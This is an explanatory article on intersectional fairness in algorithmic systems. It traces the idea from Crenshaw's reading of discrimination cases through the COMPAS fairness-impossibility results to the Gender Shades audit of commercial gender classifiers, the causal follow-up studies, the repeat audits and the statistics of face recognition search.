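# Intersectional fairness in algorithmic systems: Gender Shades, subgroup metrics and the fairness traps

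## Intersectional discrimination and the standard measures of algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people differently and how to address it when they do. These systems screen job applicants, recognise faces and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The groups are mostly based on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability for which the law restricts discrimination or most people consider it wrong. An intersectional group consists of people who share a combination of these attributes, such as Black women over 60. Single-axis evaluation tests a system for one attribute at a time. It can pass a system that does acceptably for women on average and for Black people on average but badly for Black women, a problem lawyers encountered before engineers did.

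### The General Motors case

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), five Black women sued their former employer in a federal district court in Missouri. General Motors had laid off workers during a recession under the rule "last hired, first fired". *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) recounts that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, and that every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The rule took no account of race or sex, but the women argued that it perpetuated the company's past exclusion of Black women, who could not build up seniority while the company refused to hire them.

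The plaintiffs asked to sue as Black women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Judge Wangelin refused, holding that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He thought that combining them would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended, and would let protected classes multiply without limit.

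He then considered the sex and race claims separately. General Motors had employed white women for years before the Act, so he saw no sex discrimination for the seniority rule to perpetuate. He made no finding on race, but dismissed the complaint and recommended that the plaintiffs join a race suit already under way against the same company. They objected that a suit on behalf of all Black workers was not their suit. They had a point, because the court in that other case never considered the seniority system. The women got money from that case but no back seniority, according to Powell (1996), in *The Claims of Women of Color Under Title VII*.

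Retellings tend to simplify this history. Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, for example, write that the company escaped liability for both race and sex discrimination because it had hired Black men and white women. That describes the women's predicament, but the court reached the merits only on sex. In 1977 an appeals court reopened the race claim. It let the women's loss on the seniority rule stand, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just read Title VII as protecting neutral seniority systems even where they prolong discrimination from before the Act.

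### What Crenshaw drew from it

Crenshaw objected that courts took sex discrimination to be what happens to white women and race discrimination to be what happens to Black men, so they protected a Black woman only as far as her experience matched one or the other. She called her alternative intersectionality. Mayeri (2015), in *Intersectionality and Title VII*, traces the idea further back, to the lawyer Pauli Murray, who told Congress in 1964 that a Black woman often cannot tell whether her race or her sex is the reason for an employer's treatment of her.

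A second case in Crenshaw's article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, turned on numbers. Moore said the company had passed her over for promotion, and the evidence included each group's share of the better jobs between January 1976 and June 1979:

| Group | First-level supervisors | Top five labour grades |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 70.3–76.8% | 77.9–85.3% |
| Black men | 8.9–10.9% | 3.3–8% |
| White women | 1.8–3.3% | 0–1.4% |
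| Black women | 0–2.2% | 0% |

Moore wanted to represent all the women at the firm. The courts would not let her, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not adequately represent white women. That left her with statistics on Black women alone. She was arguing disparate impact, a legal theory that relies on statistics. Under it, a plaintiff need not prove intent if an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Narrowing the group made a disparity harder to prove. The court observed that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and it declined to find a disparity from such small numbers.

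Crenshaw saw that the two complaints look inconsistent. The plaintiffs suing General Motors needed a court to accept that Black women's experience differs from white women's, while Moore, suing Hughes, needed a court to accept that a Black woman can represent women in general. Crenshaw answered by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection, the image that gave intersectionality its name. Someone standing in the middle may be hit by a car from one direction or by cars from several at once. Similarly, Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, both together, or discrimination aimed at Black women in particular. Any worse treatment or outcome tied to a combination of attributes can be called compound disadvantage. Crenshaw went further and held that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism.

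Crenshaw's argument was also about institutions, which is easy to miss when "intersectionality" is used to mean "subgroup". She pictured a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most disadvantaged at the bottom. Only the people at the top can reach a hatch in the ceiling, which opens to those who can say that they would already be upstairs but for one disadvantage. She argued that antidiscrimination law works like this hatch, correcting the single factor that spoils an otherwise acceptable process while leaving in place the arrangement that put people in the basement. She therefore denied that adding Black women to the existing framework as one more category could fix the problem.

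Scholars disagree about how far this displaces the older approach. Lawford-Smith and Phelan distinguish six claims called intersectionality, from claims about what it is like to live under several kinds of oppression to claims about what those oppressions consist of. They accept the legal claim, that gaps in the law leave some people unprotected. But they think this is a reason to add intersectional protections to the single-axis ones, not to replace them, since a white woman whose employer discriminates against women still needs an ordinary sex claim. That seems right, and it applies to measurement too. A table of results for Black women, white women, Black men and white men supplements the totals by race and by sex.

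By the mid-1990s, Mayeri finds, most American courts had stopped rejecting combined claims out of hand, though plaintiffs who bring them still fare badly.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most systems that fairness researchers study are classifiers. A classifier uses recorded data about a person to produce a score, S. Whoever uses it picks a threshold, t, and treats people who score above t differently from everyone else. Y is the actual outcome, or a recorded proxy for it, observed later. Y = 1 if the person did what the system was meant to predict, and Y = 0 if not. In criminal justice, Y usually records a new arrest, which is not quite the same as a new crime. Each person then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether S is above t and whether Y is 1 or 0.

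| | Low risk (S ≤ t) | High risk (S > t) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reoffend (Y = 0) | True negative | False positive |
| Reoffends (Y = 1) | False negative | True positive |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the top row that the system wrongly marks as high risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the bottom row that it wrongly marks as low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels, shown in the right-hand column, that turn out to be correct. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group that falls in the bottom row.

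A fairness metric compares some number of this kind between groups. Write R for a person's group, with two groups a and b, and P( ) for a probability. The standard conditions, in the form that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives them, are these:

- Statistical parity: the two groups get the decision at the same rate, whatever the truth about their members. P(S > t | R = a) = P(S > t | R = b).
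- Equal error rates: people who will not reoffend face the same risk of a false alarm in either group, P(S > t | Y = 0, R = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, R = b), and people who will reoffend are equally likely to slip through, P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = b).
- Calibration: a given score means the same thing in both groups. P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) for every score s.
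- Predictive parity, a close relative of calibration: the high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = b).

Statistical parity suits hiring or admissions, where an institution may want or need to take people in equal proportions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. The other conditions all sound desirable for any risk score, but a score can rarely satisfy them all.

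### COMPAS and the impossibility result

The conflict came to light through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at ProPublica, an American newsroom, analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. They found that the tool correctly predicted reoffending at rates within four percentage points of each other for Black and white defendants, but made very different kinds of mistake for the two groups. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that the label was equally reliable for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, called ProPublica's statistics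 faulty and its charge of racial bias unproven.

Chouldechova went back to the same data, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, had predictive parity at thresholds of 4 and above, and failed on equal error rates at every threshold. Both camps had described the tool correctly. She then showed why no adjustment could satisfy both. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of everyone and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two equal gives

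FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms or flags nobody. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. For example, if PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups, the false positive rates are 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

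Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that needs no threshold. Their three conditions are that scores be calibrated as true probabilities within each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative also have the same average score in both groups. These can conflict because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If x is the average score of the positives and y that of the negatives, then p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y = p·(1 − x + y). Since x and y are the same in both groups, groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only when 1 − x + y is zero. Then y = 0 and x = 1, which means the system predicts perfectly.

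All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that coming close to all three requires coming close to one of these two cases. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a human judge who assigned probabilities would face the same limit. It also does not establish which condition to give up.

ProPublica's processing of the COMPAS data inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, corrects the error and gets 36.2%. Chouldechova used ProPublica's filtering, so her base rates are probably too high as well. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, and the theorem requires only that the base rates differ.

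The harm from an unequal error rate depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova works through the simplest policy, in which low-risk defendants get the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the false positive rates of 45% and 28% above and a one-year gap between the penalties, Black defendants who would not have reoffended get about two extra months on average.

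### How an average hides a group

The standard measures compare two groups, which whoever runs the test chooses. A group's error rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by their size, so a small subgroup can fare very badly without changing the group's rate much. Suppose a system is tested on 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women, and its error rate is 30% for Black women and 5% for everyone else. The overall rate is about 6%. Split by sex, the rates are 5% for men and 7.5% for women, a gap few people would worry about. Split by race, they are 5% for white people and 17.5% for Black people, which is alarming but still understates the problem by almost half and wrongly suggests that Black men share it. With other numbers, the gap can disappear from both comparisons. General Motors' record on hiring women looked sound for much the same reason, because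 the women counted in it were all white.

The impossibility result still applies when results are reported separately for each combination of attributes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their definitions extend readily to more than two groups, and the more groups there are, the less likely they are to all share a base rate. Someone who wants fairness for every intersectional group still has to choose which definition of fairness to use.

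Algorithmic audits can test whether real systems hide groups in this way. These are structured tests of a system's behaviour that outsiders can often run without seeing its code. The 2018 Gender Shades audit of commercial face analysis made the question prominent by reporting results for combinations of skin type and gender. Other researchers doubt that such breakdowns are enough. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps", ways in which fairness work fails by leaving out the social setting of a system. S, Y and R do not record who chose the threshold, how arrests came to be used as a measure of crime, or what a court does with a high score. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, where a high-risk label is closer to a benefit than a penalty.

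## How the Gender Shades audit worked and what it found

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. After giving a talk about this, she ran her profile picture through four face analysis demonstrations. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, she writes on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. She could not tell from one photograph whether the errors came from her own features or from how the software handled people like her, so she built a test with 1,270 faces. She and Timnit Gebru published the results in *Gender Shades* (2018). Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sold one of the three products in the test.

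The products classify the gender of a face in a photograph as "male" or "female". Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate as high as a third should be judged against 50%, not 100%.

### Skin type instead of race

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because race is a poor label for photographs. People in one racial category can look very different, so a test filled with lighter-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how software treats darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Buolamwini (2017) gives the example of Sandra Laing, a South African whom the apartheid government classed as "coloured" because of her skin and hair, although her parents were Afrikaners. There was also a technical reason to suspect that skin type affected accuracy,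 since default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

Skin type only approximates race, which is a protected attribute. The thesis shows people from India, Peru and the Philippines who could all have the same skin type. A gap between darker and lighter faces is therefore evidence about race, but not a direct measurement of it.

The audit labeled skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. The scale has six types, from I (very pale skin that burns easily) to VI (the darkest, which never burns). The audit counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

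### Old benchmarks and a new one

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing face benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that developers use to compare systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released IJB-A in 2015, explicitly aiming for geographic diversity. Adience, from 2014, was a benchmark for classifying gender and age. One author labelled one photograph of each person by skin type. The people in both benchmarks were overwhelmingly lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

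| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

(A caption in the paper gives the 4.4% to Adience, but the chart and the text both assign it to IJB-A.)

IJB-A had only 22 darker women, so a gender classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score 95.6%. Adience had slightly more women than men but still few darker women, because its makers had balanced it on gender alone. In her thesis, Buolamwini suggests that such skews could come from how the images were selected. Adience used Flickr photographs that face-detection software had already selected, so any detector that missed darker faces would have kept them out of the benchmark. IJB-A consists of public figures, who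 are mostly men.

For the new benchmark, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the skin scale. The portraits were public, with known names and mostly consistent lighting and pose. This made them an easy test, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

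Three annotators, including both authors, labelled gender and skin type. They judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. A surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels. Merging the six skin types into two groups made the result less sensitive to labels that were one type off, a real risk when skin is judged from a photograph instead of measured.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and East Asian countries were each more accurate on faces from their own regions. None of the companies reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark in their documentation.

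### Error rates for the four groups

The table gives the percentage of each group that each service assigned to the wrong gender.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| **Darker women** | **20.8** | **34.5** | **34.7** |
| **Darker men** | **6.0** | **0.7** | **12.0** |
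| **Lighter women** | **1.7** | **6.0** | **7.1** |
| **Lighter men** | **0.0** | **0.8** | **0.3** |

The printed 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter women looks wrong. If Face++ misclassified 4.7% of the 681 lighter faces, it made about 32 errors on them. Only 3 of those errors were on men, which leaves about 29 among the 296 lighter women, or 9.8%. The thesis gives 9.86%.

Microsoft's overall accuracy on this benchmark was 93.7%, and its error rate for women was 10.7%. The rate for women is an average that hides a large difference between lighter-skinned women, at 1.7%, and darker-skinned women, at 20.8%. For Face++, a breakdown by skin type alone is also misleading. The service did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so its entire gap between skin types came from its higher error rate for darker women.

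Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but between 61.0% and 72.4% of each service's errors. Lighter men made up 30.3% of the benchmark and at most 2.4% of the errors. IBM's service also returned a confidence score with each label. The scores were near 1 for lighter faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women, whom the service misclassified more often.

The error rates for darker women hardly depend on who labelled the skin. In the thesis, where a single annotator with no dermatological training did the labelling, they were 19.6% for Microsoft, 33.6% for Face++ and 34.4% for IBM. Microsoft's error rate for darker men changed more, from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper. New skin labels cannot explain that change, because Microsoft's error rate for all men also rose, from 0.9% to 2.6%.

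### Two mislabelled measures

The paper's main table labels its accuracy figures as positive predictive values (PPV). PPV for the label "female" should be the proportion of people the service called female who were women. The printed figures are instead the proportion of women whom the service called female, which is usually known as recall or the true positive rate (TPR).

The benchmark has about 566 women and 704 men. Microsoft's service had error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, so it classified about 61 women as male and about 18 men as female. It correctly classified the remaining women, about 505.

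- Recall for women is 505 out of 566, or about 89.3%. The table prints this as PPV.
- The service said "female" 505 + 18 = 523 times and was right in 505 of them. Within rounding, that is the 96.5% that the table prints as TPR.

The text of Gender Shades explains the second figure correctly. It says the high "true positive rates" for women mean that a "female" label is more likely to be right than a "male" one, which describes PPV. The printed false positive rates are also mislabeled. The 8.3% given for women is close to the share of Microsoft's "male" labels that went to women, about 61 in 747.

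None of this changes the error rates. The paper computes them as 1 minus its "PPV", which is actually recall, so they correctly give the share of each group that a service misclassified. The other columns, read correctly, show which way the mistakes ran. Face++'s "female" label was right 98.9% of the time and its "male" label 85.1%. Among darker faces, the "male" label was right only 76.6% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the darker-skinned people it labeled as men were women.

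### Testing whether the photographs were to blame

The design had an obvious weakness, because it could not distinguish errors caused by poor photographs from errors caused by dark skin. Everyone pictured from Senegal and Rwanda had darker skin, and 97% of the Europeans had lighter skin. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose.

South Africa offered a way to separate the two. Its parliament had members of many skin types, its portraits matched the European ones in resolution, and its lighting and pose were the most consistent of all. Error rates on these 437 faces, in per cent, were:

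| Group | Faces (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 154 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
| Darker men | 192 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Lighter women | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lighter men | 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The gap remained, and every mistake Microsoft's service made was on a darker woman. Zero errors among only 27 lighter women is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, but even that is far below the rates for darker women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot account for most of the gap. The test could not rule out other differences between the women pictured as causes, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

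### Why the errors fell on darker women

The auditors could submit photographs and see the results, but they could not inspect the software or its training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists this among the limits of the early research, along with that research's failure to establish causes.

Some people suspected that physics caused the errors, because dark skin reflects less light and so gives a camera less information. According to AI News, Buolamwini replied that IBM's accuracy on darker women rose from 65.3% to 83.5% with its next version, though "the laws of physics did not change." This is good evidence against the view that the errors were unavoidable, but it doesn't show whether low contrast made the task harder for the older software.

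In her thesis, Buolamwini concluded that representation in the training data may not be the only factor behind the error gaps, which are usually attributed to a shortage of darker women in that data. She had also tested a freely available research classifier built by the researchers behind Adience. Lighter women were the largest of the four groups in Adience, at 44.6% of the people, yet the classifier misclassified 31.3% of the lighter women in the parliamentary portraits and only 0.3% of the lighter men. If examples in the training data were all that mattered, the classifier should have done about as well on lighter women as on lighter men.

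Two later teams ran experiments. One, at IBM, tested the company's own service as it stood in August 2018 and reported the results in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018). The team assembled a close replica of the benchmark with 1,204 portraits. The service correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

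They began by changing skin tone and leaving the rest of the face alone. They found that nearly all the variation in skin tone between portraits was in brightness when the images were in a colour format that stores brightness separately from hue. They could therefore lighten or darken a face by shifting the brightness of its skin pixels or, for a more realistic result, by remapping those pixels to match the brightness pattern of another person's skin. Lightening the photos of 212 dark-skinned women corrected 5 of the service's errors with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the photos of 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

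That is slightly too strong. Nine is a small share of 212, but the service had originally misclassified only about 33 of these women, so the more realistic lightening corrected about a quarter of its mistakes. It also lowered the women's average "male" score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.003 to 0.071 (95% confidence interval), which is small but distinguishable from zero.

Hair was the next suspect, because 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. The service's accuracy on women, split by skin and hair, was:

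| | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women than the light-skinned women (72% against 46%). The four percentages by skin and hair length do not quite average out to the overall accuracies the team reports, so they are better read as a pattern than as exact values. The pattern is that hair length matters a great deal, but a skin gap remains at each length.

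To remove hair, the team trained new classifiers and tested them on pictures cropped to the face. One classifier was right on 66.3% of dark-skinned women, 80.6% of light-skinned women and over 91% of men in both skin-tone groups. The team inferred that hair was not the cause of the gap. But the test shows only that a gap can arise without hair, since the commercial service was given pictures that included hair and may well have used it.

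Lastly, Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each picture that a classifier needed to label it "female" or "male". They had to use a simpler network of their own, trained on celebrity photographs, because IBM's service did not expose its workings. For women the lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The team proposed that classifiers trained mostly on women of European descent wearing make-up learn cues that work poorly for women of African descent. This is the most speculative part of their argument, since they never varied lips or make-up to see whether the classifications changed.

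Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, built their test faces from scratch. All the researchers worked at Amazon's cloud division, which also sold face analysis. They objected that attributes are correlated in the parliamentary portraits. Few of the men have long hair and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, so nobody can tell from the error rates which attribute is responsible.

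Their method used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Human raters scored 5,000 generated faces for age, gender, skin tone, hair length and other traits. The team used those scores to work out how to adjust the numbers to change mainly one trait. They then produced 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. They collected new ratings of all 8,000 pictures, which they used as the correct answers and to identify and discard fake-looking or ambiguous faces. After they also removed children and teenagers, 5,335 faces remained.

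They trained two classifiers of their own on public collections of faces. On a replica of the parliamentary benchmark, both did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial services had. On the matched faces, skin tone made no consistent difference, but women with short hair had higher error rates than women with longer hair. In a statistical model that included all the traits, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. They argue that the classifiers treat short hair as a sign of a man, and that this looks like a bias against dark-skinned women on the parliamentary portraits because more of them have short hair.

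Balakrishnan and colleagues describe flaws in the generator. It tended to add a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably masked errors on long-haired men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the model could not correct for them, and they may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify. This flaw matters most because it could hide the effect the team reported as absent. Matched faces that differ only in skin tone also share the same lips and cheekbones, so comparing them would miss the differences in facial structure that the IBM team suspected.

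Both experiments suggest that skin tone is not the main cause. Their findings about hair conflict, but they tested different classifiers, so they could both be right. The audit alone suggests adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while Balakrishnan and colleagues would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. The IBM team wanted variety in profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

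None of these findings excuses the products. A rule that short hair means "male" doesn't use skin color, much as General Motors' seniority rule didn't use race or sex, but it still puts most of the errors on darker women when more of them wear their hair short. Knowing the cause helps someone repair the software, but anyone deciding whether to use it on a population that includes darker women needs the error rates.

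### Two gender labels

All the audit's figures depend on the assumption that each person is either male or female and that an onlooker can tell which. Buolamwini and Gebru used the companies' two labels but called them reductionist, and noted that no company explained whether its labels referred to biological sex or gender identity.

Others think the problem is more fundamental than the labels. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes examined how research on automatic gender recognition treats gender and what that means for transgender people. According to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate discrimination against trans people*, Keyes studied 58 papers and found that they treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested five commercial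 services on 2,450 faces from Instagram, using people's own gender labels. The services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify non-binary genders. More training data will not fix the latter problem, because the services' possible answers do not include those genders.

In the audit's defence, a test of a product has to use the product's outputs. Buolamwini did not treat accuracy as the only issue, and in her thesis she urged scepticism about whether anyone should use gender classification. She also argued there that such software learns conventions of gender display, such as hairstyles, from its training pictures and misjudges people who depart from them. If she is right, calling a short-haired Senegalese politician a man and misgendering a transgender woman may be versions of the same mistake, though a table with four groups can reveal only the first.

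### Six types of skin

The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin responds to sunlight, so it is an imperfect way to describe appearance. Three of its six types apply to people perceived as white, leaving three for most of the world. Its descriptions also fit some groups badly, including people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes.

The countries chosen for the audit yielded few faces just above the dividing line. In the thesis's labels, only 54 of the 1,270 faces were type IV, compared with 432 of type II and 310 of type VI. A few misjudged faces therefore could not have produced the gap in the main comparison. But the results are harder to generalise, because the audit provides little evidence about people with intermediate skin tones, who make up much of the population of Asia and Latin America.

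Finer skin-tone scales exist. Buolamwini mentions a five-point scale that the National Survey of Black Americans used to distinguish skin tones among African Americans alone. In 2022 Google adopted the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed to cover darker tones better. More shades would describe people more accurately, but each would contain fewer faces, so a benchmark would need more faces overall to use them.

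### Classifying gender and identifying people

News reports often described the findings as being about facial recognition. After a follow-up audit led to headlines about Amazon, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in its *Note to Press* (2019) that journalists were confusing facial analysis with facial recognition.

The distinction is valid, and the Media Lab also draws it on its project page. Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and classification determines what kind of face it is. Verification compares a face with one stored picture, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification compares it with many, as when police look for a suspect. The parliamentary benchmark has only one photograph of each person, so it cannot be used to test verification or identification, which need at least two.

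When the original audit came out, Buolamwini said in the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018) that developers use "the same data-centric techniques" for gender classification and face recognition. This is a reason to check face recognition for similar gaps, but it does not establish that they exist or how large they are.

Researchers did find gaps in face recognition, with causes specific to that task. Recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and treats the pair as a match if the score is high enough. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures of two different women tend to score higher than pictures of two different men, while two pictures of the same woman tend to score lower than two of the same man. Women's scores for matching and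 non-matching pairs are therefore closer together, which makes matches harder to distinguish from non-matches. The difference persisted even after the team trained a system on equal numbers of men and women. For race, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied the synthetic-face approach to recognition and found the lowest error rates on white faces.

So the same concern applies to face recognition, but the audit did not measure error rates for that task. IBM's 34.7% is the rate at which one product in 2017 misclassified darker-skinned women as men, not the rate at which a police search would mistake a darker-skinned woman for someone else.

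## Repeat audits and later tests of face analysis and face recognition

Publishing a company's error rates gives it a reason to lower them. To see whether the companies had done so, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in *Actionable Auditing*. In August 2018 they ran the same parliamentary portraits through the then-current versions of the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ services. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller American firm Kairos.

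All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of it. Raji and Buolamwini found that the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Face++'s rate fell from 34.5% in 2017 to about 4%, IBM's from 34.7% to about 17%, and Microsoft's from 20.8% to about 3% or less.

Amazon and Kairos, the two companies new to the audit, did much worse. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%, though their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. Amazon's service got about 110 of the 1,270 faces wrong, and about 85 of those were darker women. Its 2018 results were similar to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier.

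Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group because nobody had measured them in 2017. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what the test looked like and could have prepared for it. *Saving Face* (2020) partly addresses the concern about preparation, because it used a different benchmark, of celebrity photographs, and companies that had already faced an audit still had smaller disparities. But it also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between intersectional groups in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. Companies seem to fix what outsiders measure, which supports publishing audits but gives little reason to assume that a company's other products improved as well.

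Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its software, and that gender classification is a different technology from the face recognition it sold to police. It also said its own tests of a newer version showed no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product should expect to find bias in its others. Amazon was right that the two tasks differ. However, its tests were weaker evidence than they sound, because comparing ethnic groups without also separating them by gender could miss a problem confined to Black women.

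The companies later withdrew or restricted some of these products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its service, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law governed it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender classification. Critics took their best-known numbers from the audits, but the timing of the 2020 decisions suggests that the protests influenced them at least as much as the audits did.

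Software that estimates age from faces has become more important since then. Websites and shops use it to keep minors away from restricted products. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first modern evaluation of this software in May 2024. It found that errors were nearly always larger for women than for men, and that accuracy also depended on region of birth, age, photo quality and interactions between these factors. Because of these interactions, the average errors for women and for West Africans are not enough to work out how often the software mistakes a 25-year-old West African woman for a child.

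### From comparing two faces to searching millions

Engineers also call verification one-to-one matching and identification one-to-many search. A search compares one picture, called the probe, with a gallery of pictures, such as a police force's custody photographs. In both tasks, the threshold is the similarity score needed for a match. When it is raised, the system makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

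A false match in a police search harms someone who had nothing to do with the crime and does not know that the search took place. By contrast, when a search misses a suspect, the investigation is no worse off than before, and when a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again.

Search also multiplies the chances of a false match. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of producing one, and a gallery holds N strangers, the probability of at least one false match is

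1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose f is one in a million and the gallery holds 1.6 million faces. The search has about an 80% chance of returning at least one stranger. If f is one in a billion, the chance is 0.16%. For a group whose f is ten times higher, the chance in the second case is 1.6%, still ten times higher. In the first case, the group's chance is practically 100%, and the ratio shrinks to 1.25 only because the search fails for nearly everyone. The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on the threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's page of current results, cautions that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure its gaps directly.

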